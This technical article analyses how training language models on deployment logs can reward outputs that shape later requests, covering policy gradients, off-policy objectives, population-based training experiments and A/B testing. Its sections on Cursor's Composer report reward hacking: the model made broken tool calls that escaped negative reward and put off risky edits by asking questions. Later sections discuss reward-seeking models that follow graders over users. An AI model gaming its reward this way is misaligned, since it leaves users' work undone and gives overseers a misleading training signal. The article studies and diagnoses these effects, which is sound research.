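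Without such conditions, retraining can converge to the wrong value or never converge. In one example from Izzo and colleagues, the loss is zθ and the average of z is a₁θ + a₀. The gradient on current data is a₁θ + a₀, and the data-response term adds another a₁θ. If training in small steps omits that term, it converges, if at all, to twice the optimal value of θ. If the developer instead retrains fully in each round and a₁ is larger than a₀, θ can alternate between −1 and 1 forever.

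A stable point is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. The developer can test for stability by retraining on the deployed model's data and checking whether a better model emerges. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that confirming an optimum requires comparing models on the data each would induce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since the data there never contradict the model. At p = 0, a developer would see 65% approval and find that the occasional B answer did worse.

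### Returns that include later requests

Policy gradients can count later requests, and in much of reinforcement learning they do. The updates in earlier sections leave them out because they score each output by the reward on its own record. The alternative is to score it by its return, the sum of that reward and the rewards that follow:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The update for each output is then G_t ∇log π(y_t|x_t), where the return G_t replaces the single reward.

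This formula has no term for the world's response, so it may seem that it should miss the change in requests too. To see why it doesn't, write the probability of one user's whole sequence of requests and outputs:

P(x₁) π(y₁|x₁) P(x₂|x₁, y₁) π(y₂|x₂) P(x₃|x₂, y₂) …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The probabilities of the user's requests, given what came before, don't contain the model's parameters, so their derivatives are zero and only the model's scores remain. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the environment still strongly affects which sequences occur, even though its derivative drops out. If B answers lead to easier requests, high rewards tend to follow B answers in the log, and B's returns include those rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as replacing a question about how the system evolves with one about how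 an action's score correlates with the value that follows.

The two-style log shows this once the developer links each answer to the same user's next request.

| | After an A answer | After a B answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of this answer | 69% | 59% |
| Chance that the next request is easy | 50% | 90% |
| Approval of the next answer | 63% | 83% |
| Approvals over both answers | 1.32 | 1.42 |

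B is ahead by 0.10, which is the correct slope. Looking further ahead would not change this, because in this example an answer affects only the next request.

The developer can also use the link between records to calculate the score that was missing from the four-field log. About 31% of easy requests follow a B answer and 69% follow an A answer. The average score of the answers that precede an easy request is therefore 0.31 × 5 − 0.69 × 1.25 = 0.69, which is the score of an easy request in the earlier table. When the world responds to individual outputs, and the log records which output came before which request, the developer can calculate the world's score for a type of request by averaging the model's scores for the outputs that preceded it.

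The discount determines how much of this the update includes. B's advantage over A is −0.10 + 0.20γ, so the update favours A if γ is below 0.5 and B if it is above. With γ = 0, the return is just the reward on the output's own record, and the slope is −0.10 again. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, note that a discount of zero at some point ends the accumulation of rewards but not the sequence of events. The model's answer still affects the user's next request, but the update doesn't include that effect.

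Contextual-bandit training effectively sets this discount to zero. Splitting the log into separate episodes does the same at each boundary. A coding agent trained on the outcome of a whole task gets credit for early steps that help with later steps in that task, but not for leaving code that makes the next task easier.

Full returns still leave out effects that don't pass from one logged output to the same user's later records. If a user recommends the service to a friend, the friend's requests belong to another sequence. People may also react to the model as a whole, for example by trusting it less after reading about its mistakes. Request probabilities then depend directly on the parameters, so their derivatives no longer drop out of the gradient. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this case and defines stable and optimal policies. In one of its examples, always taking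 one action is stable, but a policy that takes the other action a quarter of the time can get more reward.

### Old requests in off-policy learning

Returns don't fully solve the problem when the log comes from an older model. Off-policy methods in reinforcement learning often maximise the excursion objective,

J_μ = Σ_x d_μ(x) v_π(x),

where d_μ(x) is the share of time that the old policy μ spends in situation x, and v_π(x) is the expected return from following the new policy π from there. The name comes from Sutton and colleagues' description of an imagined excursion, in which the system starts wherever the old policy has brought it, follows the new policy for a while, and then goes back to the old one. But a deployed policy doesn't go back, and over time it determines which situations arise.

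Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson (2019) warn in *Generalized Off-Policy Actor-Critic* that the excursion objective can mislead about how the new policy will perform once deployed, because it weights states by how often the old policy visited them. Their example is an agent that repeatedly chooses between two loops. With a discount of 0.6, the first state on the inner loop has a value of about 5 and the first on the outer loop about 3.6, so the excursion objective favours the inner loop. But the outer loop contains the most valuable state of all, and an agent that keeps going round it earns a higher average reward.

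The two-style model behaves similarly. With a discount of zero, the excursion objective is the approval rate on the old mix of requests, so it gives the mistaken prediction of 68% at p = 0.1. For any discount below 0.5, it favours lowering p, even though this would reduce settled approval. Importance weights on the answers don't help, because they leave the share of easy requests unchanged.

Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, consider the excursion objective sensible for learning several policies in parallel from one stream of experience, when each would take over only briefly from the current behaviour. They consider it unsuitable for a policy that will replace the old one from the start of each episode, which is what a developer plans when training the next version of a chatbot.

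Graves and colleagues also show that many off-policy methods don't follow the gradient of the objective they are meant to maximise. These methods include the new policy's effect on the current choice but omit its effect on the value of later choices. The omission does no harm if the model can respond separately to every situation. If the model can't distinguish two situations, however, training can settle on a suboptimal policy. Graves and colleagues prove that this happens in an example with three states.

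In principle, importance weights could also correct the mix of situations. The developer would multiply the weights of all past actions, so that each situation counted in proportion to how often the new policy would reach it. Sutton and colleagues report that researchers largely abandoned this approach because the product is extremely noisy and becomes unworkable when the interaction never ends.

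Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise called the counterfactual objective. It weights situations by an imaginary process that follows the new policy at each step with probability γ̂ and otherwise restarts from the old policy's mix of situations. With γ̂ = 0 this is the excursion objective, and with γ̂ = 1 the weights match the new policy's long-run mix. The gradient has one term for how the policy changes the value of each situation and another for how it changes the mix of situations. The second term has the same role as the data-response term. In the two-style example with a zero discount, the predicted approval at p = 0.1 falls from 68% at γ̂ = 0 to 67% at γ̂ = 0.5 and 66% at γ̂ = 1.

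Zhang and colleagues found that even partial correction can change the result. A γ̂ of 0.6 was enough to produce a different solution in the two-loop problem, and 0.2 was enough in simulated robot tasks, where their method outperformed earlier ones. But the method learns the new mix from consecutive situations, so it needs a log that links each request to the next.

The same gap exists within a single long answer, because token-level weights leave the preceding text uncorrected, a criticism that *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) makes of GRPO. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, prove a limit on the resulting error in the estimate of expected reward:

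error ≤ 2 A_max (Σ_t ε_t)².

Here ε_t is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of possible tokens at position t, and A_max is the largest advantage of any action under the old policy. If ε_t is 0.0001 at each of 1,000 positions and A_max is 1, the error is at most two percentage points. If ε_t is 0.001 instead, the limit is 200 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

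Because the error grows with drift over the whole sequence, Hu and colleagues discard entire answers when their measure of average drift exceeds a threshold. In one long training run, accuracy kept improving with this rule but levelled off after about 4,000 updates without it.

This limit depends on the square of the drift, so the error shrinks quickly as the policies get closer. The error in the two-style prediction is 0.2 times the change in p, so halving the change only halves the error. Hu and colleagues' return covers everything to the end of the sequence, but the two-style log stops at the user's reaction and omits the next request. A small step size therefore does not protect against effects outside the record.

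The table shows which routes each update differentiates through.

| Update | Reward on its own record | Whether the record is kept | Same user's later requests | Other people's requests and texts | Next model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all records | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cross-entropy on approved records | First step only | First step only | No | No | No |
| Policy gradient with single rewards | Yes | As a neutral reward | No | No | No |
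| Policy gradient with importance weights | Yes | As a neutral reward | No | No | No |
| Policy gradient with full returns | Yes | As a neutral reward | Yes, if the log links them | No | No |
| Full derivative of settled approval | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | No |

The entry "as a neutral reward" means that a dropped record adds nothing to the gradient, as if its reward had equalled the baseline. The filter becomes part of the reward, which is why training did not penalize Composer's invalid tool calls. The entry "first step only" is used because filtered fine-tuning matches a policy gradient only at the start.

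The last column is "no" throughout. Every update uses outputs to change the parameters of the next model, but none favours an output because of the change it would cause. Even the full derivative omits this effect, because it measures how the parameters affect a model's performance if the developer deploys it and doesn't train it further. To include the effect, a developer would also have to differentiate through the next training step.

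### Is language-model training blind to consequences?

Some alignment researchers have argued that ordinary language-model training does not take the consequences of a model's outputs into account. The training text already exists and the model's outputs cannot change it, so training favours an output only for matching the text. In particular, training gives the model no incentive to choose a word because it would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

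This claim is about the training signal and doesn't rule out foresight in the model. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, later positions use information computed at earlier ones. Training therefore shapes the early computations partly to help predict later words, and a model may work on the end of a passage while still producing the beginning. It can also imitate people who plan ahead. But the target words are fixed, so the model can't lower its loss by steering the text.

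According to the argument, p_θ doesn't depend on θ, so the data-response term in the full derivative is zero. This is correct for text written before the model existed. Proponents accept that the argument becomes unreliable when models train on model-generated text, because the data then depend on how the model behaves, as they clearly do in a deployment log.

Training on a log doesn't necessarily reward the model for its effects on later data. For example, the developer of the two-style model could also use cross-entropy to train it to predict whether each request will be easy or hard. At p = 0.2, the lowest possible average loss on this task is 0.68. If the model answered only in style B, 90% of requests would be easy, which would make them much more predictable and allow the loss to fall to 0.33. But the cross-entropy gradient doesn't push the model towards B, because it treats the logged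 requests as fixed and so leaves out the data-response term, even though that term is no longer zero.

Training on users' reactions takes the effects of outputs into account. When the developer keeps only the outputs that users approved, even cross-entropy training favours outputs for an effect they had on somebody. Policy gradients do the same through rewards, and full returns extend this to effects on the user's later requests. Reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning also takes effects into account, because each token becomes part of the input for the next and the reward depends on the conclusion the reasoning reaches.

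The argument's conclusion therefore holds for a single gradient step of cross-entropy on an unfiltered log, even though its premise about the data is false in that case. The argument doesn't establish what happens over many rounds, when the developer also chooses which records to keep and which models to deploy.

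## How training can reward influence on later data unintentionally

Between training rounds, developers choose which models to deploy and which records to keep. Both choices can favour a model that influences its own later data, even if that influence is not part of any loss function or gradient step.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed simple tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour, and it can improve the system's measured performance. For example, a news recommender that drives away unpredictable readers becomes more accurate without predicting anyone's clicks better. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience,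 and revealed otherwise. More B answers would raise the two-style model's settled approval, but a policy gradient with single rewards makes them rarer, so the model's incentive to give them is hidden.

### A prediction that changes the next target

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be 0 on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's variance from the expected loss on the next step. If that variance is greater than 0.25, predicting just over 0.5 gives a lower expected total loss over the two steps.

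Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. It differentiates only the current loss, which always pulls the second prediction back towards 0.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a process that compares learners and changes how they learn. They used population-based training (PBT), which trains many copies of a learner in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, PBT ranks the copies by performance and replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Performance was the same squared error, measured on the last step of the interval. In large populations, the learners often failed the test by giving up accuracy on the second number to make the first one predictable.

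### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward on the current step by 0.5 and lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always defects averages a reward of −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The two-style model has the same trade-off at a fifth of the scale, since a B answer lowers approval by 0.10 now and raises approval of the next answer by 0.20.

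In this test, the designer wants an agent that attends only to the current reward, so the agent passes by defecting and fails by cooperating. Its one parameter sets its probability of defecting, and it learns by REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero. The agent almost always learned to defect without an outer loop, but often learned to cooperate when population-based training (PBT) was used as the outer loop.

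Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent for PBT to copy, and with shorter intervals, which give PBT more chances to copy one. Krueger and colleagues largely prevented cooperation by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive.

### Longer horizons and correlated states

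One explanation for the failures is that the outer loop has a longer horizon. If an interval lasts several steps, the reward at the end partly depends on the agent's earlier actions. Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing PBT with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the agent's parameter to maximise total reward over the interval. The agent then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

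But PBT produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the agent's policy and its current state. An agent that is likely to cooperate now was probably also likely to cooperate on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better state. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time averages a reward of −0.05 per step, compared with −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Even a ranking based on a single step therefore tends to favour the more cooperative agent.

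Defectors gain an advantage, but only briefly. In an example with five cooperators, one switches to defection and earns 0.5, so PBT copies it. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step, while the remaining cooperators still earn 0.

Krueger and colleagues checked that correlation alone could be enough by testing Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set the discount to zero and used no outer loop. If both states were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so it usually earns −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

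This result was fragile. In the full set of 30 runs, only 10 agents kept cooperating. Krueger and colleagues also had to start each agent in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row and received −0.5. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

A similar correlation can arise in deployment if a developer pools logs from different model versions. Suppose one version of the two-style model gave B answers 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and the developer has 1,000 settled records from each. Easy requests make up 54% of the first log and 86% of the second, so most B answers are in the log with easier requests. In the pooled data, users approve 71.4% of B answers and 68.6% of A answers, although A's approval rate is ten percentage points higher on both easy and hard requests.

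A reward model that can't distinguish easy requests from hard ones would therefore learn to score B higher. In this case the mistake favours the style that improves settled approval, but only because B caused the easier requests. If the second version had happened to be in service during a month when requests were easier for other reasons, the pooled data would look the same, and the reward model would still learn to score B higher.

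### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click, and its output determined which article appeared at the top of the page. Seeing the top article always increased that user type's interest in similar articles. Users who were more interested in the top article also became more likely to come back.

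The researchers trained 20 copies of the network with ordinary supervised learning. In one condition, PBT also replaced the least accurate copies with the most accurate ones every ten steps. With PBT, the networks became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

More accurate recommendations might change users more regardless of the training method, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Networks trained with PBT caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more change above it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The results also required the mix of users to start out roughly even and to change faster than the users' interests did.

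### What the toy environments establish

One could object that these environments were built to contain the incentive and little else. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built the recommender's effects on its users into the simulation, which they describe as extremely crude. They kept the unit tests simple so that failures would be easy to interpret. In a realistic environment, a learner might ignore a revealed incentive because it was too hard to exploit, so passing the test would mean little.

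The experiments show that adding an outer loop can change what a system learns even when the performance measure stays the same. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in practice. Population-based training copied parameters directly and repeatedly among up to 1,000 learners, whereas a company might compare a handful of language models in a month.

A direct test on language models would simulate users whose requests depend on earlier answers, reward each answer separately, and compare training with and without selection between versions. No published experiment seems to have done this.

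The closest evidence comes from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), which studies traits that become more or less common in a model's outputs even though the reward doesn't target them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so correct answers and copied answers tended to coincide.

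Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be measured from the output alone, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A trait spreads if the outputs that become more likely have more of it than average.

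An output's influence on the next request can be such a trait. When an update lowers the two-style model's p from 0.20 to 0.19, ω is 0.95 for B answers and 1.0125 for A answers. The chance s that the next request is easy is 0.9 after B and 0.5 after A. The covariance of ω and s is −0.004, so the share of easy requests falls from 58% to 57.6%. If users had preferred B answers for reasons unrelated to later requests, the same kind of update would have raised p and made later requests easier as a by-product.

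Training can reward influence in this way without an outer loop, but only if influence and immediate reward are positively correlated. In the prisoner's dilemma they conflict, so this side effect can't explain why the agents cooperated. The relevant covariance there is between cooperation and reward across agents, because the more cooperative agents had higher rewards and PBT made more copies of them.

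The experiment on arithmetic questions shows that, within 100 updates, a language model can acquire a behaviour that nobody rewarded. It doesn't test influence on later data, because the researchers chose the questions and suggestions independently of the model's answers.

### Choosing checkpoints and A/B test winners

Developers run an outer loop when they use long-run results to choose between checkpoints, learning rates or data filters. Each choice may be between only two versions, which is much weaker selection than population-based training (PBT), but it can depend on effects that no gradient step included.

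Google has automated much of this process at YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. A fast loop tests the proposals offline, and a slow loop runs A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the most important business metrics. On the main YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the changes people had launched through the usual process in the previous six months. *RecHarness* (2026) describes a similar system and characterises Google's slow loop as checking proposals against delayed business metrics, which can reflect changes in what people watch and how often they return. The published gains don't show how much came from changes in users and how much from better predictions of what they already wanted.

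The two-style example shows how an outer loop can reverse the effect of training. Suppose training lowers p from 0.20 to about 0.19, but two runs with different random seeds end at 0.17 and 0.21. The developer gives each candidate to a separate group of users and compares approval rates.

| | Candidate with p = 0.17 | Candidate with p = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on users' first requests | 67.3% | 66.9% |
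| Approval once requests have settled | 66.7% | 67.1% |

A developer who looks only at first requests will choose the candidate with fewer B answers, while one who waits for later requests will choose the other. The second choice raises p from 0.20 to 0.21, even though the average training run lowered it. If this happens every round, B answers become steadily more common.

The difference is only 0.4 points, so the developer would need about 110,000 records per candidate for the difference to be twice its standard error. A small company would mostly be choosing at random. A service with millions of requests a day could easily detect the difference if each user stayed with one candidate. If the service instead chose a candidate at random for every request, both candidates would get the same mix of easy and hard requests, and the one with fewer B answers would win however long the test lasted.

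Tuning a hyperparameter can have an even larger effect, because it changes what later gradient steps reward. With linked records, the two-style model's update favours B if the discount is above 0.5. A developer who tried several discounts and kept the one with the best approval after a month would choose one above 0.5, perhaps without knowing why it worked, and the gradient itself would favour B from then on.

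Selecting on long-run results isn't necessarily a mistake, but even after approval has stabilized, it doesn't indicate whether B answers solve users' hard problems or just discourage users from asking hard questions.

### How Composer avoided negative rewards

An output can also affect later training by determining whether the record of it is used as training data. This happened with Composer, the coding model that Cursor retrains every five hours. Users' feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour.

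Jackson and colleagues report that, in A/B tests with Composer 1.5, a measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first improvement may partly reflect which edits the model attempted. If Cursor calculates persistence per edit, a model can raise it by avoiding risky edits.

Both problems that Cursor found involved ways of avoiding a bad score. In the first, Composer habitually made broken tool calls while Cursor was discarding them from the training data.

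An example with invented numbers shows why training encouraged these calls. Suppose Composer fails a task 80% of the time, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call adds nothing to the gradient, as if its reward were 0, so it is the better option. With these rewards, the same is true of any task where the chance of success is below 50%.

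Suppose Composer makes a broken call in 5% of 1,000 attempts at such tasks. The table shows the total push on the logit of making a broken call under three training methods. A positive push makes broken calls more common.

| Outcome | Number | Policy gradient, broken calls discarded | Policy gradient, broken calls scored −1 | Filtered fine-tuning on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 190 | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
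| Failure | 760 | +38 | +38 | 0 |
| Broken call | 50 | 0 | −47.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | +28.5 | −19 | −9.5 |

In the first method, records of broken calls contribute nothing to the update. Broken calls become more likely because of the 760 failures, each of which makes a real attempt less likely and shifts probability to the model's other possible actions. Scoring broken calls as −1 reverses the net effect, which is essentially how Cursor fixed the problem.

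A baseline could also have reduced the problem. If the developer subtracts the average reward of the remaining attempts at these tasks, −0.6, successes count as +1.6 and failures as −0.4. Their effects on training then cancel, so broken calls become neither more nor less common. But deployment logs rarely provide such a specific baseline. If the developer instead uses the average over all tasks, and most tasks are easier, training again favors broken calls on hard tasks.

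Filtered fine-tuning on approved outputs doesn't have this problem, because it discards failures as well as broken calls and has no negative rewards for the model to avoid. The remaining successes contain no broken calls, so training on them makes such calls rarer.

But it does favour anything that gets through the filter, including failures like those that Kongsilp's polite customers approved. The filter also changes which tasks the model trains on. If Composer succeeded at 90% of its attempts at an easy task and 5% of calls were broken, 1,000 requests would provide 855 training examples, compared with 190 from the hard task.

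The second problem was that Composer learned in training to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Composer should ask when a request is ambiguous, but under Cursor's reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

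Cursor treated broken calls as failures, but it couldn't sensibly do the same with every question. With the invented rewards above, a developer could instead subtract 0.2 for each question. Asking would then have a higher expected reward than editing only if the edit had less than a 40% chance of success. A question also changes the next record, because the user's reply may make a vague request clear. If the reward for the eventual edit doesn't count towards the question, the developer has to guess how large the penalty should be.

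Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend, is harder with real users, because they want the work done and will object if it isn't. This is true only if their objections reach the trainer. A user might well have complained about an invalid call, but the complaint wouldn't have affected training because Cursor had discarded the example. Monitoring how often the model edits or makes invalid calls can reveal such problems even when the reward doesn't.

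### What training reinforces and what a model pursues

Jackson and colleagues say that Composer deliberately made broken calls because it had figured out that they would prevent a negative reward. But by the calculation above, a policy gradient would produce the same habit even in a model with no concept of training, just as the agent in the prisoner's dilemma, which had one parameter and couldn't plan, learned to cooperate.

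Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A model can do either without the other. A simulated boat that learns to spin in circles for points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A coding model is reward-seeking if it decides not to cheat on its tests because it expects a grader to catch it, even though it behaves as the developer wanted.

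Composer's broken tool calls were reward hacking, regardless of what happened inside the model. Cursor hasn't published evidence that would show whether Composer was also reward-seeking, such as examples of its reasoning before these calls.

If broken calls are only a habit, giving them a negative reward should remove them. A reward-seeking model might instead look for another gap in the scoring, and some gaps could involve influencing users or the log.

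Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models reward-seeking. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a smaller replication, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model. The two models were trained differently, so the effect may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning.

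Varied training data may be one factor. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training favours reward-seeking, because reasoning about reward works in many environments while a specific trick works in only a few. In this model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. If the argument carries over to real models, the effect could be strong when training on deployment logs, since users bring a huge variety of tasks.

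Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the idea from models that pursue reward to models that pursue whatever gets them selected. For a deployed model, this could include passing the filter that chooses training records or winning the A/B test that decides which version is kept. Such a model would have a reason to influence later data even where the gradient did not reinforce that influence. This is a hypothesis, and none of the experiments with Composer or PBT tested it.

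A rise in some behaviour is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. For broken tool calls, a developer would want to distinguish the pressure created by discarding records from any pressure towards reasoning about reward. The developer could start by training two copies of the same checkpoint on the same log, discarding the broken calls for one copy and scoring them as failures for the other. If the second copy stops making broken calls but develops new ways of avoiding a bad score, discarding records wasn't the only cause.

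## Measuring how a deployed model changes its own data

A model can change its later data even if no update rewards it for doing so. In the two-style example, policy-gradient training makes users' requests harder as a side effect. The unit tests for hidden incentives check whether training teaches a model to influence its data. A developer also needs to know how large that influence is in a live service, where users change for other reasons too.

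### Eleven rounds of a cooperative game

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, used the same card-collecting game as Kojima and colleagues but reversed the roles. The person writes the instructions, and the agent moves through the 3D world to carry them out. While the agent moves, the person can press a button to mark its behaviour as good or bad. The system converts each press into a reward of +1 or −1 for the latest action, allowing 0.2 seconds for human reaction time. An action without feedback usually takes the reward of the next action that has one, if that action comes within eight steps.

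After each round, Suhr and Artzi trained a new agent from scratch on all the data collected so far, including an initial set of games between people. They used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero and gave each example from an earlier agent an importance weight capped at 1.

Over eleven rounds, players wrote 46,573 instructions in 3,368 games, and the share that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The players had also gained practice over those rounds, so Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents side by side, assigned them at random and didn't tell players which one they had. The last agent scored 83.6%. The first agent scored 70.4%, up 3.7 points from its original 66.7%, although its parameters hadn't changed. Those 3.7 points came from changes in the players, and Suhr and Artzi round their share of the total 16.9-point improvement to 20%.

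The 13.2-point gap between the two agents is solid evidence that training worked. The 3.7-point change is less certain because it was measured on 400 sampled instructions, which gives it a standard error of nearly 3 points. It is also unclear how much of the change the agents caused. Players might have improved just by learning the game, and no group kept the first agent for all eleven rounds to show the effect of practice alone.

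The instructions did change in ways that would help any agent. The share that mentioned exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while the share that mentioned several fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Instructions with several cards are harder to follow, and one mistake can spoil the rest. Players referred to landmarks such as trees and ponds in 13.5% of instructions, down from 17.9%. They also left more of the walking to the agent, taking 8.9 steps themselves per set of cards, down from 10.0.

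Suhr and Artzi knew that the agent's behaviour affected its later data, but they treated the task as a contextual bandit for three reasons. Games with human players are expensive, and bandit methods need fewer examples than methods that maximise total reward. The bandit objective is also close to that of supervised learning, which makes training more stable and predictable. Finally, the feedback was noisy and hard to match to particular actions, and more complex methods rely on assumptions about such feedback that might not hold. The choice was reasonable for a game in which following the current instruction rarely makes the next one harder, but it would be a poor one for the two-style model, where the immediate reward and the effect on later requests conflict.

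### Keeping an old model in service

A developer can turn this redeployment into a routine check by keeping an old model and a group of users who never leave it. Suppose the two-style developer lowers p, the share of B answers, from 0.2 to 0.1 for a random half of users and keeps the other half on the old model. Once requests have settled, each model also answers a small random sample of the other group's requests. This gives four approval rates:

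| | Old model answers (p = 0.2) | New model answers (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from users of the old model | 67% | 68% |
| Requests from users of the new model | 65% | 66% |

On either group's requests, the new model scores one point higher than the old one. But the new model's users send harder requests, which lowers either model's score by two points, so the service scores one point lower overall. A developer who only compared the two models on the same requests would conclude that the update had worked. The sample of requests sent to the other model has to be small, because each of its answers also affects what that user asks next.

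Keeping one group on the old model also helps distinguish the new model's effects from outside causes. If requests get harder for everyone during exam season, approval falls in both rows of the table, whereas an effect of the new model appears only in the second. Suhr and Artzi's design had no such group, so it could separate the agent's improvement from the players', but it couldn't show whether the players improved through practice or through the agents' influence.

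If the log includes the old model's probabilities, the developer can use importance weights to estimate the 68% before deployment. The actual result of 66% may then mean that users are responding to the model, but the gap could also have other causes, such as capped weights or too few records. An estimate that is right for users' first requests and wrong for later ones suggests that users are responding to the model, because a faulty estimate would usually be wrong from the start.

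A developer can detect the shift much sooner from the mix of requests than from the approval rate. Easy requests fall from 58% to 54% of the total, and that difference is twice its standard error with only about 1,200 records from each group. The one-point difference in approval requires about 18,000 per group. The developer must use the same classifier throughout, because changes from retraining it on each new log could look like a shift in the data. The classifier must also sort requests by a property that matters, since one that recorded only the topic could miss a change in difficulty.

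A fixed set of test requests can't detect how a deployed model changes its own data. Suhr and Artzi tested each agent on held-out instructions from games between people, using a stricter score that also depends on where the agent stops. The score rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4. The instructions never changed, so this improvement came entirely from the agent, and the test doesn't measure how players adapted.

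### Randomising requests or users

Most services test a new version by assigning it at random, and the result can depend on what they randomise. The two-style log already randomises single requests, because the model picks a style at random for each answer. This allows a fair comparison of immediate approval, but it misses B's effect on later requests, because the easier requests that follow B answers raise approval of A just as much.

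The developer can instead give each user one style and keep it for many rounds.

| Design | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise each request | 69% | 59% |
| One style per user, first request | 69% | 59% |
| One style per user, later requests | 65% | 75% |

Users who always get answers from B send easier requests after their first, which puts B ten points ahead from the second request on. A trial that ended after one request per user would miss this lead and give the same wrong answer as randomising individual requests.

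Switching users between styles in blocks of requests gives results between those of picking a style for every request and keeping each user on one style. Suppose the service picks a style at random, with equal chances, for each block of k requests from a user. The first request in each block depends on the previous block's style, so only the other k − 1 show the current style's effect. B's average lead is then 10(k − 2)/k points, which is −10 for single requests, zero for blocks of two and +8 for blocks of ten. In a real service, an answer's influence may last for weeks, so the blocks would have to be much longer.

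Suhr and Artzi ran a second experiment of this mixed kind, with five versions of the agent deployed at the same time. Each player cycled through all the versions in a fixed random order, switching only between games. Games in the longer experiment averaged about 14 instructions. The comparison is fairer because every version plays with the same people. This design can measure how a version affects later instructions in the same game, but habits that players learned from one version carried over to the next.

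Even randomising users misses the effects they have on one another. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. If only a few drivers avoid a predicted traffic jam, it still happens and the prediction looks accurate, but the prediction is wrong if everyone avoids the jam. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the error could be after full release, which depend partly on the number of test users and on how many of them changed their behaviour. These limits get looser as more people respond, so a trial is less informative about the remaining users when the model changes behaviour more. A developer who expects users to influence one another can randomise whole companies or cities, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

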